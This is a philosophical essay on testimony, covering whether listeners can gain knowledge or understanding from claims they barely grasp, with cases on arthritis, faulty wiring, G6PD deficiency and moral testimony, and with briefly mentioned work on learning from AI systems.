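Sanford Goldberg complained in 2007 that epistemologists had hardly discussed how listeners work out what speakers say, because they assumed that listeners nearly always get it right. He is particularly interested in what he calls radical communication, where people know very little about each other's assumptions or habits of speech. For example, a traveller might ask a stranger the way and get a one-sentence answer. Goldberg thinks any theory of testimony should allow the traveller to learn something from the answer.

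Goldberg argues that the traveller must come to believe the very claim the stranger made. When we learn from testimony, we rely on the speaker. If someone challenges us, we can refer them to the speaker, and if the claim is false, we can blame her. We could hardly do this for a claim she never made. He uses this to argue that the meanings of words depend partly on things outside the minds of their users. The patient and her doctor understand "arthritis" very differently. If he can still tell her that she has it, and she can believe exactly what he said, then something other than their private understanding must give the word its meaning for both of them.

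Pollock also refers to Goldberg when discussing the idea that testimony is "thin", meaning that people need not understand what they pass on. Together these ideas suggest how someone could reliably take in a claim she barely grasps. She needs good hearing, a place in the community that uses the word, and an intention to use it as others do, but she doesn't need to know any medicine. As long as she correctly registers the word "arthritis", she will believe what the doctor said.

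This works best for single words, but much of what speakers mean is not in their words. Pollock uses the example of someone who says "There is milk in the fridge" to a guest who wants coffee. Taken literally, the sentence is true even if the only milk is a dried drop on the ceiling of the fridge. The guest can reliably recover that literal claim, but it is no use to her. The speaker means something richer, which depends on background assumptions. Two people rarely share all of these, so the guest will probably end up with a slightly different claim. Pollock concludes that if listeners must believe exactly what speakers say, they either learn very little from testimony or seldom learn anything.

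Someone could respond that a close match is enough. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, among others, think communication succeeds when the listener's thought sufficiently resembles the speaker's. The guest will find her milk even if she and her host have slightly different ideas of how much there has to be. This seems right, but it helps the patient less. A listener can usually tell which differences matter if she knows roughly what a remark is about, but someone who has no idea what arthritis is cannot tell a small misunderstanding from a serious one.

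### Arthritis, bursitis and arteritis

A more direct reason to doubt that the patient can know is that she cannot tell arthritis from bursitis, an inflammation of the small sacs of fluid around the joints. Alvin Goldman made famous a similar case in which a man drives through countryside full of fake barns, fronts that look real from the road. By chance he looks at the only real one and thinks, "That's a barn." Most philosophers say he doesn't know that it's a barn, because he could not have told it from the fakes. So perhaps the patient doesn't know that she has arthritis either.

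But unlike the man among the fake barns, the patient has someone to tell the conditions apart for her. If she had had bursitis, the doctor would have said "bursitis", and she would have believed him. In the same way, you can learn from a birdwatcher that the bird in the hedge is a linnet even if all small brown birds look the same to you.

The doctor can rule out other diseases, but he cannot rule out every mistake about what he said. If the patient had grown up in Burge's second community, where "arthritis" covers a wider class of ailments, she would not have noticed any difference. But her belief and the doctor's statement would both have been about that wider class, so she would still have believed what he told her. Begby describes a similar argument Burge makes about knowledge of one's own mind. If I think "I believe that water slakes thirst", I reuse whatever concept of water is in the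 belief itself, so I cannot misreport the belief by using a different one. Likewise, the patient uses one concept both to believe that she has arthritis and to report that the doctor said so. As long as she gets that concept from the people whose language he speaks, it will match his. She can believe what she heard even if she cannot say what distinguishes her concept from that of her counterpart in the second community.

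The patient is more likely just to mishear. Arteritis is an inflammation of the arteries, and to someone who has never heard either word it sounds much like "arthritis". A listener who knew what the words meant would notice that the doctor was talking about blood vessels. The patient might go home believing she has the wrong disease. Even if she hears correctly, whether she knows her diagnosis depends on how easily she could have misheard it. A quiet room and a printed letter would help her more than a vague idea of what joints are.

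Pollock argued in 2021 that ignorance also prevents her from noticing when something is wrong with the claim itself. If a careless doctor told her that she had arthritis in her thigh, she would not object, though a better-informed patient would. Yet the Acceptance Principle allows her to believe him only if she has no stronger reasons not to.

A patient who cannot recognise evidence against a diagnosis can still learn from a doctor, just as a three-year-old learns from his parents without recognising much of the evidence against what they tell him. If her doctor almost never says anything she should doubt, she loses little by being unable to catch it. If she lives among quacks, she will believe all their diagnoses, and will not have knowledge even when one happens to be right. She cannot make up for a speaker's faults as an informed listener sometimes can, so she has to be lucky in her speakers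 or choose them well.

### An illustration with numbers

In this invented example, a specialist makes 1,000 statements, 99% of which are true. A listener correctly works out what she is claiming in 70% of them and mistakes the other 30% for different claims. The listener is equally likely to misunderstand true and false statements.

After each statement, the listener could believe either that whatever the specialist said is true, or the specific claim she took the specialist to be making. The first belief will be right 990 times. It doesn't depend on whether she understood the statement, so only the specialist's mistakes can make it false.

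How often the other belief is right depends on what happens when the listener misunderstands. Let $q$ be the chance that the claim she wrongly comes away with is true anyway. Then the chance that her belief is true is

$$0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times q = 0.693 + 0.30q.$$

| What the listener believes | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| What the specialist said is true | 990 | 10 |
| The claim she took the specialist to make, if her misreadings are never true ($q = 0$) | 693 | 307 |
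| The same, if half her misreadings are true ($q = 0.5$) | 843 | 157 |
| The same, if her misreadings are true as often as the specialist's statements ($q = 0.99$) | 990 | 10 |

Peet's MURDERER is like the last row, because the wrong reading would have been just as true as the right one. A listener who hears "There isn't any food" when some of its readings are true and others are false is closer to the row above. With $q = 0.5$, she makes about sixteen times as many mistakes by believing the claims as by believing only that the specialist spoke the truth. Although 843 of her beliefs are true, at most 693 of them are candidates for knowledge from the specialist's testimony in Goldberg's sense, because in the other 150 she believes something the specialist didn't say.

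A more accurate specialist would hardly help the listener. If all 1,000 statements were true, the number she both understood and was right about would rise only from 693 to 700. If the specialist's accuracy stayed the same but the listener understood 90% of the statements, that number would rise to 891.

These are frequencies, whereas safety depends on whether a particular belief could easily have been false. With an average of 70%, half the statements might be everyday ones that the listener always understands, and the other half technical ones that she gets right 40% of the time. She could then know what she learns from all the true everyday statements, but even her correct beliefs about the technical ones would be mostly luck. She most needs to be able to tell which kind of statement she is hearing.

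### Knowing only that a sentence is true

The listener could therefore take the safer course of believing only that what the specialist said is true. This belief can be knowledge, even of an ordinary kind. The lorry driver understood his passenger's remark that the Welsh sign was true, so the Acceptance Principle covers it. He knows from her testimony that the sign was true, just as he might know from her that it was new.

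Only the pharmacist vouches for what he tells his customer. She can tell from his tone and grammar that he is presenting something as true, but the Acceptance Principle doesn't entitle her to accept a claim she can't understand. She has to reason that pharmacists know about pills, that this pharmacist is serious, and that what he said is therefore probably true. So she needs positive reasons to trust him. Reductionists say all listeners need such reasons, and anti-reductionists can agree that she does in this case. She has them, as do most people in a pharmacy.

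The listener also needs the sentence to express something. The guru's remark about John Lennon did not, so his followers cannot know that it is true, however honest he is.

The customer's belief can be more or less cautious. "What he just said is true" can be correct even if she misheard every word, but once she has left the shop she can learn nothing from it. "The sentence 'Grapefruit juice potentiates simvastatin' is true" is a little riskier, because she may have got a word wrong, but she can look up "potentiates" at home, which she could not do if she had remembered only her guess at what the pharmacist meant. Suppose that she has the words right, and that the pharmacist and her dictionary are each right 99% of the time. Then about 98% of the time she will work out what the pharmacist claimed and the claim will be true, compared with 69.3% for the listener who guesses.

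## Whether understanding can be passed on by telling

Philosophers disagree about whether speakers can give listeners explanatory understanding just by telling them things, as they can give them knowledge. After looking up "potentiates", the pharmacist's customer may know that grapefruit juice makes her pill act more strongly but still have no idea why. The pharmacist could have told her that the juice blocks an enzyme. But if all she knows about enzymes is that they do something in the gut, she could believe him and be just as puzzled.

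### The boy and the faulty wiring

The case of the house with the faulty wiring comes from Duncan Pritchard. In his version, his own house burns down and he understands why. He tells his young son that the wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes him but cannot see how it could have. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows why the house burned down but does not understand why.

Alison Hills describes in detail what such a listener lacks. She thinks that people who understand why something happened have the connection between the event and its cause under their control. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, quotes her list of the six abilities this control requires. The boy has some of them, at least in part.

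| What Hills requires, applied to the fire | Can the boy do it? |
|---|---|
| Follow somebody else's explanation of the fire | Only a very short one. An electrician would soon lose him. |
| Explain the fire in his own words | Hardly. He can say that the wires were bad, but nothing about what bad wires do. |
| Conclude from the faulty wiring that there was (probably) a fire | Only because his father has told him that the one caused the other. |
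| Draw similar conclusions in similar cases | A little. He may worry if he hears that his grandmother's wiring is faulty, but not if he hears that she has plugged six heaters into one socket. |
| Name the wiring as the cause, given the fire | Yes, from memory. |
| Name the right cause in similar cases | Only by luck. He might blame the wiring for any fire. |

Hills thinks that understanding consists of abilities like these, but Greco (2018), in *Education and the Transmission of Understanding*, thinks that the boy just needs more knowledge. He adapts Aristotle's idea that to understand something is to know its causes, which come in four kinds. A house might burn down because there was an explosion, because it was made of wood, because the owner wanted the insurance money, or because houses are the sort of thing that can burn. Greco adds other kinds of dependence, such as that of a whole on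 its parts, and defines understanding as systematic knowledge of such relations. The boy already knows one of them, and his father could help him understand the fire better by telling him that damaged wires can get hot and that hot wires can set wood alight.

If Greco is right, people should be able to transmit understanding in the same way as knowledge, though it may take longer. On Hills's view, the answer depends on whether telling people things can give them abilities.

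Hills also thinks that people can come to understand something by luck. Suppose a student happens to pick the only accurate book about a war from a shelf of bad ones. Perhaps she does not know why the war began, since she could easily have picked another book. But she can explain why it began and say what might have prevented it, so she seems to understand. Morita thinks such intuitions suggest that we judge knowledge by how people acquired it, and understanding by what they can do.

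### Does the boy really know why?

Paulina Sliwa and Hazlett both doubt this conclusion. Hazlett objects that philosophers rely on intuition to say that the boy doesn't understand, but on a theory to say that he knows why the house burned down. According to the theory, knowing why it burned down is just knowing that it burned down because of such-and-such. Hazlett thinks philosophers should use intuition for both claims or theory for both. If we go by intuition, the boy might equally well say that he doesn't really know why the house burned down, because he can't see how wiring could do that. Hills believes that most people find it natural to say that someone knows why but doesn't understand why. Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test this.

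Other philosophers have tried to close the gap by arguing that knowledge already brings the abilities on Hills's list. Emily Sullivan, for example, discusses a girl who learns that old nine-volt batteries in a cardboard box started a fire in her house. Sullivan thinks that if the girl knows this, she can work out that AA batteries would not have started it. Morita answers that to know this, the girl only needs to be able to tell whom to believe. Morita seems right. Nine-volt batteries are riskier because both terminals are at the same end, where a bit of metal can easily connect them, and the girl could not work that out from what she has heard.

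Xingming Hu has a better example. A child says that her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but has no idea what would have happened if she had not. She does not seem to know that her push moved the car. So knowing a cause does require the ability to answer some questions about what would have happened otherwise. Morita replies that the child would need this ability just to understand the word "because". Pritchard's son presumably has this ability, since he can say that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. But he could not say whether the house would have burned down if the electricity had been off.

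Hazlett may be right that ordinary usage does not distinguish knowing why from understanding why. The boy still lacks something that an electrician has, whatever we call it, and we can ask whether his father could give it to him by telling him things.

### What pessimists claim

Pessimists, as Hazlett calls them, hold that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the same sense that it can transmit knowledge that something is so. They can still accept that people learn a great deal from teachers. Linda Zagzebski, a pessimist, says that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions in which students come to understand. To support their view, pessimists must show more than that attempts to transmit understanding often fail, because attempts to transmit knowledge fail too.

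The idea that understanding cannot be passed on by telling goes back to Plato. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes jurors who reach the right verdict from hearsay about something only an eyewitness could know. He says they lack *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge". Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, explains that Myles Burnyeat and other scholars prefer "understanding" because almost everyone today thinks people can get knowledge from testimony, so knowledge cannot be what Plato thought the jurors lacked. Burnyeat also thought Plato had a point, since a schoolboy can know from being told that one thing follows from another, but has to see for himself how it follows.

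Besides Zagzebski, the pessimists include Hills and, with some qualification, Pritchard. Boyd (2017) notes in *Testifying Understanding* that Pritchard's example suggests people cannot get understanding from testimony, although Pritchard does not explicitly argue this. The optimists include Boyd, Sliwa, Adam Green, Grimm and Hazlett.

Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, illustrates the pessimists' contrast with two rules. The first is that if a speaker knows something, and a listener believes it on her word and has no good reason for doubt, then the listener knows it too. To find an exception, Jennifer Lackey had to imagine a man so infatuated with his neighbour that he would have believed her report of a killer whale whatever the evidence against it. The second is the same rule applied to understanding a subject, and anyone who has been to a lecture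 can think of exceptions. As an undergraduate, Gordon listened carefully to lectures on Donald Davidson's theory of mind and believed what the lecturer said, but she understood the theory only after going home and drawing several diagrams.

### Five arguments

Hazlett reconstructs five pessimist arguments that testimony cannot transmit understanding. Each has one premise about understanding and another about testimony. To contrast understanding with knowledge, pessimists must add that knowledge lacks the feature that understanding is said to have in each argument.

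| Argument from | First premise | Second premise |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | Understanding is an intellectual achievement. | Nothing that people get by testimony is an intellectual achievement. |
| Feeling | Understanding requires a sense of understanding. | Testimony cannot transmit feelings. |
| Ability | Understanding is a kind of intellectual ability. | Testimony cannot transmit abilities. |
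| Acquaintance | Understanding is a kind of acquaintance. | Testimony cannot transmit acquaintance. |
| Form | Understanding is not propositional. | Everything testimonial is propositional. |

In his argument from achievement, Pritchard defines an achievement as a success that is due to ability and that either overcomes a serious obstacle or takes a lot of ability. Hazlett rejects both premises. Understanding can be effortless, as when someone comes home to a shredded pillow and a guilty-looking dog. Boyd adds cases in which the understanding comes from a speaker. For example, if you have ever played a video game, you will understand how to play Pong as soon as somebody tells you to move the paddle and hit the square.

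Learning from testimony can be hard work. The listener must have the concepts the speaker uses, work out what he means and judge whether to trust him. In one of Grimm's examples, a man tells his friend that phonemes can take variant allophones. She may have to study some linguistics before she can believe this, let alone know it.

Pritchard could reply that the pillow and Pong are too trivial to involve real understanding, but Boyd also offers a case that is not trivial. Pritchard counts it as an achievement when Tiger Woods sinks a long putt, because it takes great skill even though Woods finds it easy. By that standard, a physicist who immediately understands a new result when a colleague describes it has also achieved something, and she has done so through testimony. This seems decisive, because whether understanding took effort or skill does not settle whether it came from a speaker.

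According to the argument from feeling, understanding requires the experience of something puzzling suddenly making sense, and a speaker cannot hand that experience over. Hazlett points out that the argument is invalid, because knowledge also requires things that a speaker cannot hand over, such as the concepts in the claim, and people still get knowledge from testimony. The first premise is doubtful too, because the feeling seems to be a result of understanding. If your car is straining and you suddenly realise that the parking brake is on, you have the feeling because you have understood. You probably won't have it when you see the dog with the pillow.

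Pessimists who argue from ability must hold that understanding consists of abilities. If it only required them, the argument would be invalid in the same way as the one from feeling. Hazlett thinks that the abilities result from understanding. People can predict the effects of a new policy, for example, because they understand why the climate is changing. One might object that people often come to understand something by explaining it, so the ability comes first. Hazlett compares them to a guest groping for the light switch in a dark hotel room. Once the guest finds it, he knows where it is, and from then on he is able to find it. In the same way, people may manage to explain something once, come to understand it by doing so, and only then have the ability to explain it.

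Hazlett also questions Hills's claim that abilities always take practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to test meat by touch. If you touch your thumb with your index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels like rare meat. If you add your middle finger, it feels like medium rare, and so on until all four fingers are touching the thumb and it feels well done. People who have read this can test a steak at the first attempt. Grimm describes a novice who makes a passable chicken tikka masala by following a friend's instructions. Adam Carter and Ted Poston would say that such instructions only extend a skill the learner already had. Grimm answers that this novice had no relevant skill except following directions.

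Whether the abilities on Hills's list are part of understanding or a result of it matters less than Hazlett suggests. If understanding reliably produces them, a listener who still lacks them after an explanation has not understood. The more important question is whether telling people things gives them these abilities, and it evidently does for some listeners but not for others. An electrician who hears that faulty wiring burned the house down, for example, can do everything on the list.

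The argument from acquaintance would explain why Plato's jurors fell short, since they were not at the scene of the crime. People can be acquainted only with what they have encountered, so nobody can know the streets of Kinshasa in this sense without having been there. But people understand events that happened long before they were born, and Hazlett asks what it would mean to be acquainted with natural selection. In a more modest version of the argument, understanding only has to be based on acquaintance. That may sometimes be true. Perhaps nobody can understand why a basketball tactic works without watching it in play. But some knowledge also depends on seeing for oneself, so this does not distinguish understanding from knowledge.

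The fifth argument draws on Zagzebski's remark that people often represent what they understand with maps, graphs, diagrams or models. Hazlett replies that people represent some of their knowledge this way too. He knows where Traverse City is in Michigan, but to tell you he would have to point to a spot on his hand, because that part of the state is shaped like a mitten. He still knows that the city is *there*, which is true or false like anything else people know. So the use of maps and diagrams does not show that understanding lacks propositional content. The second premise, that everything testimonial is propositional, depends on what counts as testimony.

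### Explaining, showing and telling stories

Hazlett thinks that counting only statements as testimony is too simple. A speaker can show a listener how somebody danced by imitating the dancer. A story can get a reader to share a perspective. If a writer describes a town through driving directions, for instance, the reader will see it as a driver would. Explaining something also often involves more than stating facts. Hitchcock explained suspense by comparing a bomb that goes off under a table, which is only a surprise, with one that doesn't go off. In an example of Green's, a friend asks a man whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert. He refuses to choose, and says that she steals the show at dinner parties and that they exhaust her.

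Hazlett proposes three signs that a listener has acquired something by testimony. She is entitled to refer challengers to the speaker, she is entitled to blame him if he was wrong, and she would give up what she acquired if she found that he was not credible. The first two signs come from Goldberg, and Hazlett adds the third. Hazlett argues that all three can apply to understanding that comes from an explanation.

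This is only partly convincing. Suppose the father tells his son that electricity can make a damaged wire very hot, and that this one was touching a wooden beam. The boy takes both facts on trust, and if either is false he can blame his father. But he has seen paper catch fire, so he can work out for himself how a hot wire could set fire to a beam. If a friend asks how that is possible, he does not need to refer her to his father. Hazlett says that his three signs are absent when a speaker persuades someone by argument, and they seem to be absent from this part of the boy's understanding too.

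Optimists and pessimists disagree partly about what the word "testimony" means. If it means telling people that something is so, then explaining combines testimony with help in putting the facts together. Optimists can count the whole explanation as testimony, and in that sense testimony obviously transmits understanding. But pessimists never denied that explanations help people understand, and Zagzebski's good teacher presumably gives plenty of them.

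Still, explanations differ in practice from bare statements. Besides making statements, a speaker who is present can, as Gordon mentions, ask questions, get rid of false beliefs, and remove whatever stops a listener from putting together facts that she already believes. A listener who has only a list of true statements has to do all this for herself.

Greco thinks that even a series of lectures can transmit understanding, since it can transmit systematic knowledge of causes. He suggests we doubt this because we expect more from education. Chemistry students spend time in the laboratory mainly to learn how to run experiments, so that they can discover things nobody has told them. They could learn the results of the experiments from a book.

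### What is left of pessimism

Pessimists think that speakers can hand over knowledge whole but can hand over understanding only in pieces, which the listener must assemble, so they haven't really passed it on. Grimm argues that listeners have to assemble both, and that how easily they can do so depends on how well prepared they are. He once heard an announcement at Paddington Station that a passenger's illness had delayed his train. He and everyone else on the platform at once understood why they were waiting. They knew nothing about the illness, but Grimm thinks that even a little understanding counts, just as a person who passes on a mild case of flu has still passed on the flu. Boyd describes such listeners as fitting new information into connections they have already grasped.

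Grimm concludes that knowledge and understanding are equally easy to transmit to people with the right preparation. But the two require different preparation. The boy knows enough to learn from his father's sentence that faulty wiring caused the fire, but not enough to understand from it how the wiring caused the fire. Setting aside Hills's cases of luck, it is hard to think of a listener who comes to understand why something happened from a sentence that does not let her know what caused it. Telling people the cause of something therefore gives knowledge to everyone who grasps the claim and has enough reason to believe it, but understanding only to those who can already connect the cause with the effect.

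This part of the argument from ability survives, and it is the best of the five. It is much weaker than Zagzebski's view that people can never acquire understanding by testimony, because many listeners have the necessary background, and a speaker can supply more of it by telling them more. But the speaker cannot be sure in advance how much more he will have to say. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, similarly conclude that speakers can transmit understanding, but under significantly different conditions from knowledge. They present this as a case against the standard, pessimistic view, yet the original claim was only that understanding and knowledge are not transmitted in the same way.

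In *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, Tanigawa (2025) gives a new argument for pessimists, who deny that it can. His argument allows that understanding is sometimes easy to gain and knowledge sometimes hard. He distinguishes objective justification, a reliable link between a belief and the truth, from subjective justification, which depends on the believer's own standards. If you have a reliable hunch that it will rain tomorrow, you have only the objective kind, which Tanigawa thinks is enough for knowledge but not for understanding. Suppose a father has both kinds of justification for believing that the wiring caused a fire. When he tells his son, he passes on the objective kind, so the boy knows it too. He cannot pass on the subjective kind, because whether the boy acquires it depends on what else the boy knows and can do.

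The argument confuses grounds with explanations. By his own standards, the boy has excellent grounds for believing that the wiring caused the fire, since his father said so. Tanigawa replies that these are not the father's grounds, but the boy would be just as puzzled if he had them. Suppose his father had simply read the fire inspector's report, and the boy reads it too. The boy might then have every reason his father has for blaming the wiring and still not see how wiring can start a fire.

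Federica Malfatti argues in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?* (2020) that it can. She rejects three arguments for the standard view that it cannot, which appeal to the effort that understanding takes, to the trust that testimony involves, and to the fact that nobody can grasp something for somebody else. As Tanigawa reports, she distinguishes a strict conception of transmission from a liberal one. On the strict conception, the listener depends entirely on the speaker, who deserves all the credit. People rarely transmit even knowledge this way, since listeners have to interpret what they hear and decide whether to believe it. On the liberal conception, the speaker's testimony only has to play a robust and salient part in causing the listener to understand, and speaker and listener can share the credit.

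The liberal conception makes optimism easier to defend but less interesting. Gordon's lecturer surely did a lot to help her understand Davidson, even though she did the decisive work at home with her diagrams. Tanigawa readily accepts that speakers transmit understanding in the liberal sense, and he still considers himself a pessimist.

In *Understanding by Testimony*, Gilbertson (2020) observes that Malfatti criticises arguments against the transmission of understanding but gives no positive argument for it. He strengthens one of the arguments she rejects so that her objection no longer applies, then shows that the stronger version also fails. He infers that if speakers cannot transmit understanding, the reason is not the kind of trust that testimony involves. He then gives a positive argument for transmission, though he thinks a puzzle about it remains.

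### Speakers who do not understand

In the cases so far, the speaker understood what he was explaining. Malfatti argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (2019) that listeners can gain understanding from a speaker who lacks it. In her example, a science teacher called Lilith privately believes that global warming is natural and will reverse itself. When the principal asks her to teach a seminar on climate change, she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the science, and explains clearly to her students how greenhouse gases warm the planet. They trust her and believe what she tells them.

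Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding what the theory is about. Lilith understands the theory very well. She knows what it claims and how the claims fit together, and she can use it to explain why sea levels are rising or to predict when a glacier will disappear. You can understand a theory in this way without believing it, as historians can with Ptolemy's astronomy. But Malfatti denies that Lilith understands climate change itself.

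Many philosophers would say that Lilith lacks understanding because she has false beliefs about the subject. Catherine Elgin and others think that false assumptions do not always prevent understanding. For example, physicists explain the behaviour of gases with a model in which molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, though no real gas is like that. Malfatti argues that Lilith fails even by this more relaxed standard, because she rejects the better of the two theories she knows, has no answer to it, and disagrees with nearly all the experts.

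The teacher's students, however, believe outright that human activity is warming the planet, because she does not add "according to the theory" when she tells them so. Malfatti concludes that they understand climate change although their teacher does not. Malfatti models her argument on Lackey's case of a creationist teacher who gives her pupils knowledge of evolution that she does not have herself.

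One objection is that Lilith is only passing on what climate scientists already understand. Malfatti therefore imagines that Lilith's sister, who studies animals in southern India, tells her about a plague of rats there. Lilith works out that rising temperatures must have killed the cats that used to eat the rats, and tells her students. They are then the first people to understand the plague, since nobody else has thought of the explanation and Lilith does not believe the theory behind it. The science in this example is shaky. Lilith expects the region to warm especially fast because it is so polluted, but the main greenhouse gases spread around the whole world. But any correct new use of the theory would make the same point.

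Malfatti's case shows that a speaker need not believe an explanation to give others understanding, but not that she can do so without grasping how it works. Lilith, the teacher in the case, can answer her students' questions because she sees how the parts of the theory fit together. She lacks only belief in the theory, which is what students can pick up from an assertion.

Some principles hold that listeners can gain knowledge or understanding from a speaker only if the speaker already has it. If AI systems have neither, these principles are also an obstacle to learning from them. In 2025, Baggio examined such principles to see whether AI systems might still give users knowledge or understanding that the systems lack.

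A speaker who can explain even less than Lilith can sometimes still give a listener understanding, provided the listener knows more to begin with. Malfatti sets this possibility aside because it is so straightforward. Suppose Pritchard's son tells an electrician that faulty wiring burned his house down. He cannot explain how, but she understands why the house burned down as soon as he tells her the cause.

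## What an ill-understood belief is good for, and how people overrate it

Pritchard's son could tell an electrician something that meant more to her than to him, and patients do the same for doctors. Suppose a doctor tells a man, "You have G6PD deficiency, so you must never take primaquine." The man had not heard of either before. He gathers that primaquine is a malaria drug and that the deficiency has something to do with his blood, and he believes what the doctor said.

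The doctor knows that the enzyme G6PD helps protect red blood cells from oxidation. In people who inherit a deficiency of it, primaquine can make the cells burst faster than the body replaces them.

### What the patient can do, and where he gets stuck

The patient can refuse primaquine. He can also work out that he should refuse a tablet with an unfamiliar brand name if the leaflet lists primaquine as an ingredient. If he falls ill abroad, he can tell a doctor that he has G6PD deficiency, and she will know to avoid several drugs he has never heard of. He also has some idea whom to ask if he wants to learn more. Wilkenfeld (2016) found that people are more willing to defer to someone as a potential expert when they judge that the person understands the subject.

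The name of the condition may be the most useful part of what the doctor said, though it is the part the patient understands least. If the doctor had said only "Never take primaquine", the patient would have had the same instruction but nothing to look up, and could not have warned anyone about other drugs.

His belief doesn't help him when he is offered a different drug. Years later a dermatologist offers him dapsone for a rash. Dapsone can also destroy his red cells, but he believes only that he must avoid primaquine, and it may not occur to him to mention his blood to a skin doctor. Someone who understood the problem would at least ask whether dapsone had the same effect.

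He also has trouble judging exceptions. One kind of malaria can lie dormant in the liver and come back months later, and primaquine is one of very few drugs that clear it. Doctors therefore sometimes give the drug to people with the deficiency once a week instead of every day, and monitor their blood closely. If a specialist proposes this, the patient cannot tell whether she is making a sensible exception or a dangerous mistake.

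Finally, he may get conflicting advice. Suppose a second doctor tests him and says his enzyme level is normal. This can happen soon after an attack in which many of his red cells burst, because the cells with the least enzyme are gone and the young cells that replaced them contain more. A haematologist would ask about the timing of the test, but the patient knows only that two doctors disagree.

### Hardwig on thinking for yourself

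A listener who does not understand a claim might decide to study the matter and make up his own mind. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argued that this would usually make him less rational. Hardwig's layman has not done the research behind the claim and perhaps never could. He cannot judge how good the research is, and may not even understand how it supports the claim, but he can have good reasons to think that an expert has done it. Opinions that come from long and systematic inquiry are less likely to be wrong than opinions that don't, so if he prefers his own opinion, he gives up a better-supported opinion for a worse one.

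A layman can study enough to stop relying on a particular expert, but he relies on too many experts to do this for all of them. Hardwig says that a layman who tried to do without any experts would have "crude" and "untested" beliefs. He can check one expert by asking others, as people do when they ask their doctor about the local cardiologists, but then he is relying on the others. He can also raise objections, but if the expert considers an objection and rejects it, Hardwig thinks the layman may have to accept that it is a bad one even though it still seems good to him.

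In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) describes a tension between people's desire to think for themselves and their desire for the truth, because the best available way to get the truth is typically to rely on someone else.

Hardwig has less to offer when experts disagree. He grants that unless the layman can find out which expert is better, he must suspend belief or, if he can't, settle the question on some nonrational basis. He insists only that a patient with conflicting medical opinions should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on it. This is good advice, but reading up can still help the patient question his doctors without diagnosing himself. If he learns that a recent attack can distort the test, he can ask the second doctor whether she allowed for that, and she can correct her diagnosis if she hadn't.

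Hardwig also claims that the layman's reasons are not evidence for what he believes, because the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layman learns that an expert has evidence for it. That is true of the case the expert could make, but the layman did not have the expert's evidence. Given what he knows, the diagnosis makes it much more likely that he has the deficiency, and most people would call that evidence. Hardwig's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since it needs only the premise that the expert is more likely to be right.

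Hardwig then asks whether the layman can have knowledge. His example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reports an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. He concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community knows it.

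The first of these seems right about evidence, but the physicists' case does little to show that people can know what they do not understand. The physicists rely on one another for measurements, but they all know what the measurements are of. Another of Hardwig's cases is closer to the patient's. An eminent physicist tells him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He does not know what a quark or a fundamental particle is, but he checks her credentials and finds them unsurpassed. He asks whether he now knows what she told him, but does not answer directly. He surely knows that her sentence is true. Whether he knows anything about quarks depends on whether he has borrowed her concepts, as Recanati would say.

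### Why the patient is slow to notice a mistake

A belief that someone barely understands is easy to misapply. The patient might remember that his problem was with a malaria drug and refuse all malaria tablets before a trip to Uganda, thinking he was being careful, even though several would have been safe for him. He would notice nothing wrong until he caught malaria, because his belief leads him to expect almost nothing that he could check. A doctor would expect the wrong drug to cause dark urine and a falling blood count within days, so if she gave it to him, she would recognize her mistake when those signs appeared.

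He is also slow to notice when something undermines his belief. Pollock argued that the patient with arthritis could not recognise evidence against a diagnosis. The man may already have such evidence in the dates of his attack and his test, which he remembers but may never connect.

If he read that the first doctor had bought her degree, or that the laboratory had mixed up its samples, he would start to doubt what she told him, because he needs no medical knowledge to see that these are reasons to distrust a source. Hardwig remarks that such attacks on a person matter more when a layman is talking to an expert than among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. A layman has to judge the person instead, so he will tend to miss any mistake that an honest and competent person makes.

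Deference can even lead people to dismiss doubts they know enough to raise. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which participants saw the output of medical AI systems with explanations. Many failed to notice when the explanations conflicted. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some said that "the model must know something I don't". Hardwig would want a layman to react to an expert in roughly this way, but it is a bad policy for someone who knows the facts, and people are not always good at telling which position they are in.

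### Doing right on someone else's word

Nobody thinks less of the patient for refusing primaquine solely on his doctor's advice. Many philosophers feel differently about moral testimony, where one person tells another that something is right or wrong. In Hills's example, Eleanor has always enjoyed meat. A friend she knows to be reliable tells her that eating it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her without thinking further about it.

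Hills accepts that people like Eleanor may gain moral knowledge, but argues that they still lack the grasp of reasons they need to act well. To act well, in her view, is to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and a person can't reliably do that without grasping those reasons. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, Eleanor should give it up for that reason, but she gives it up because it is wrong, which she believes on her friend's word. Hills adds that people ought to be able to justify their actions to others, which Eleanor can't do.

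Sliwa replies that moral knowledge is enough. On her view, a person deserves credit for an action if she does it because she wants to do what is right and knows that this is right. Someone who asks a wise friend what to do, and then does it at some cost to herself, may be acting from that desire and knowledge. Refusing to ask can be worse than asking. A manager who is unsure whether he is treating an employee fairly, but won't consult anyone because he wants to work it out himself, seems to care too much about his own role.

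Which of them is right may depend on the action. Suppose a man's wife tells him that he owes his sister an apology, and he trusts her judgement. He knows that he should apologise, but he cannot do it properly until he understands what he is apologising for, which his sister will want to know. Here Hills is clearly right. But if his wife had told him that he ought to give some of his bonus to famine relief, he could do that perfectly well on her word, without understanding why, and the people who got the food would have no reason to complain.

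Some of the unease about Eleanor may come from how hard it is to find out who is reliable about ethics, though Hills stipulates that the friend is. Eleanor also has the same practical problem as the man with the blood condition. She will not know what to do about oysters, which may not feel anything, or about a deer killed by a car.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

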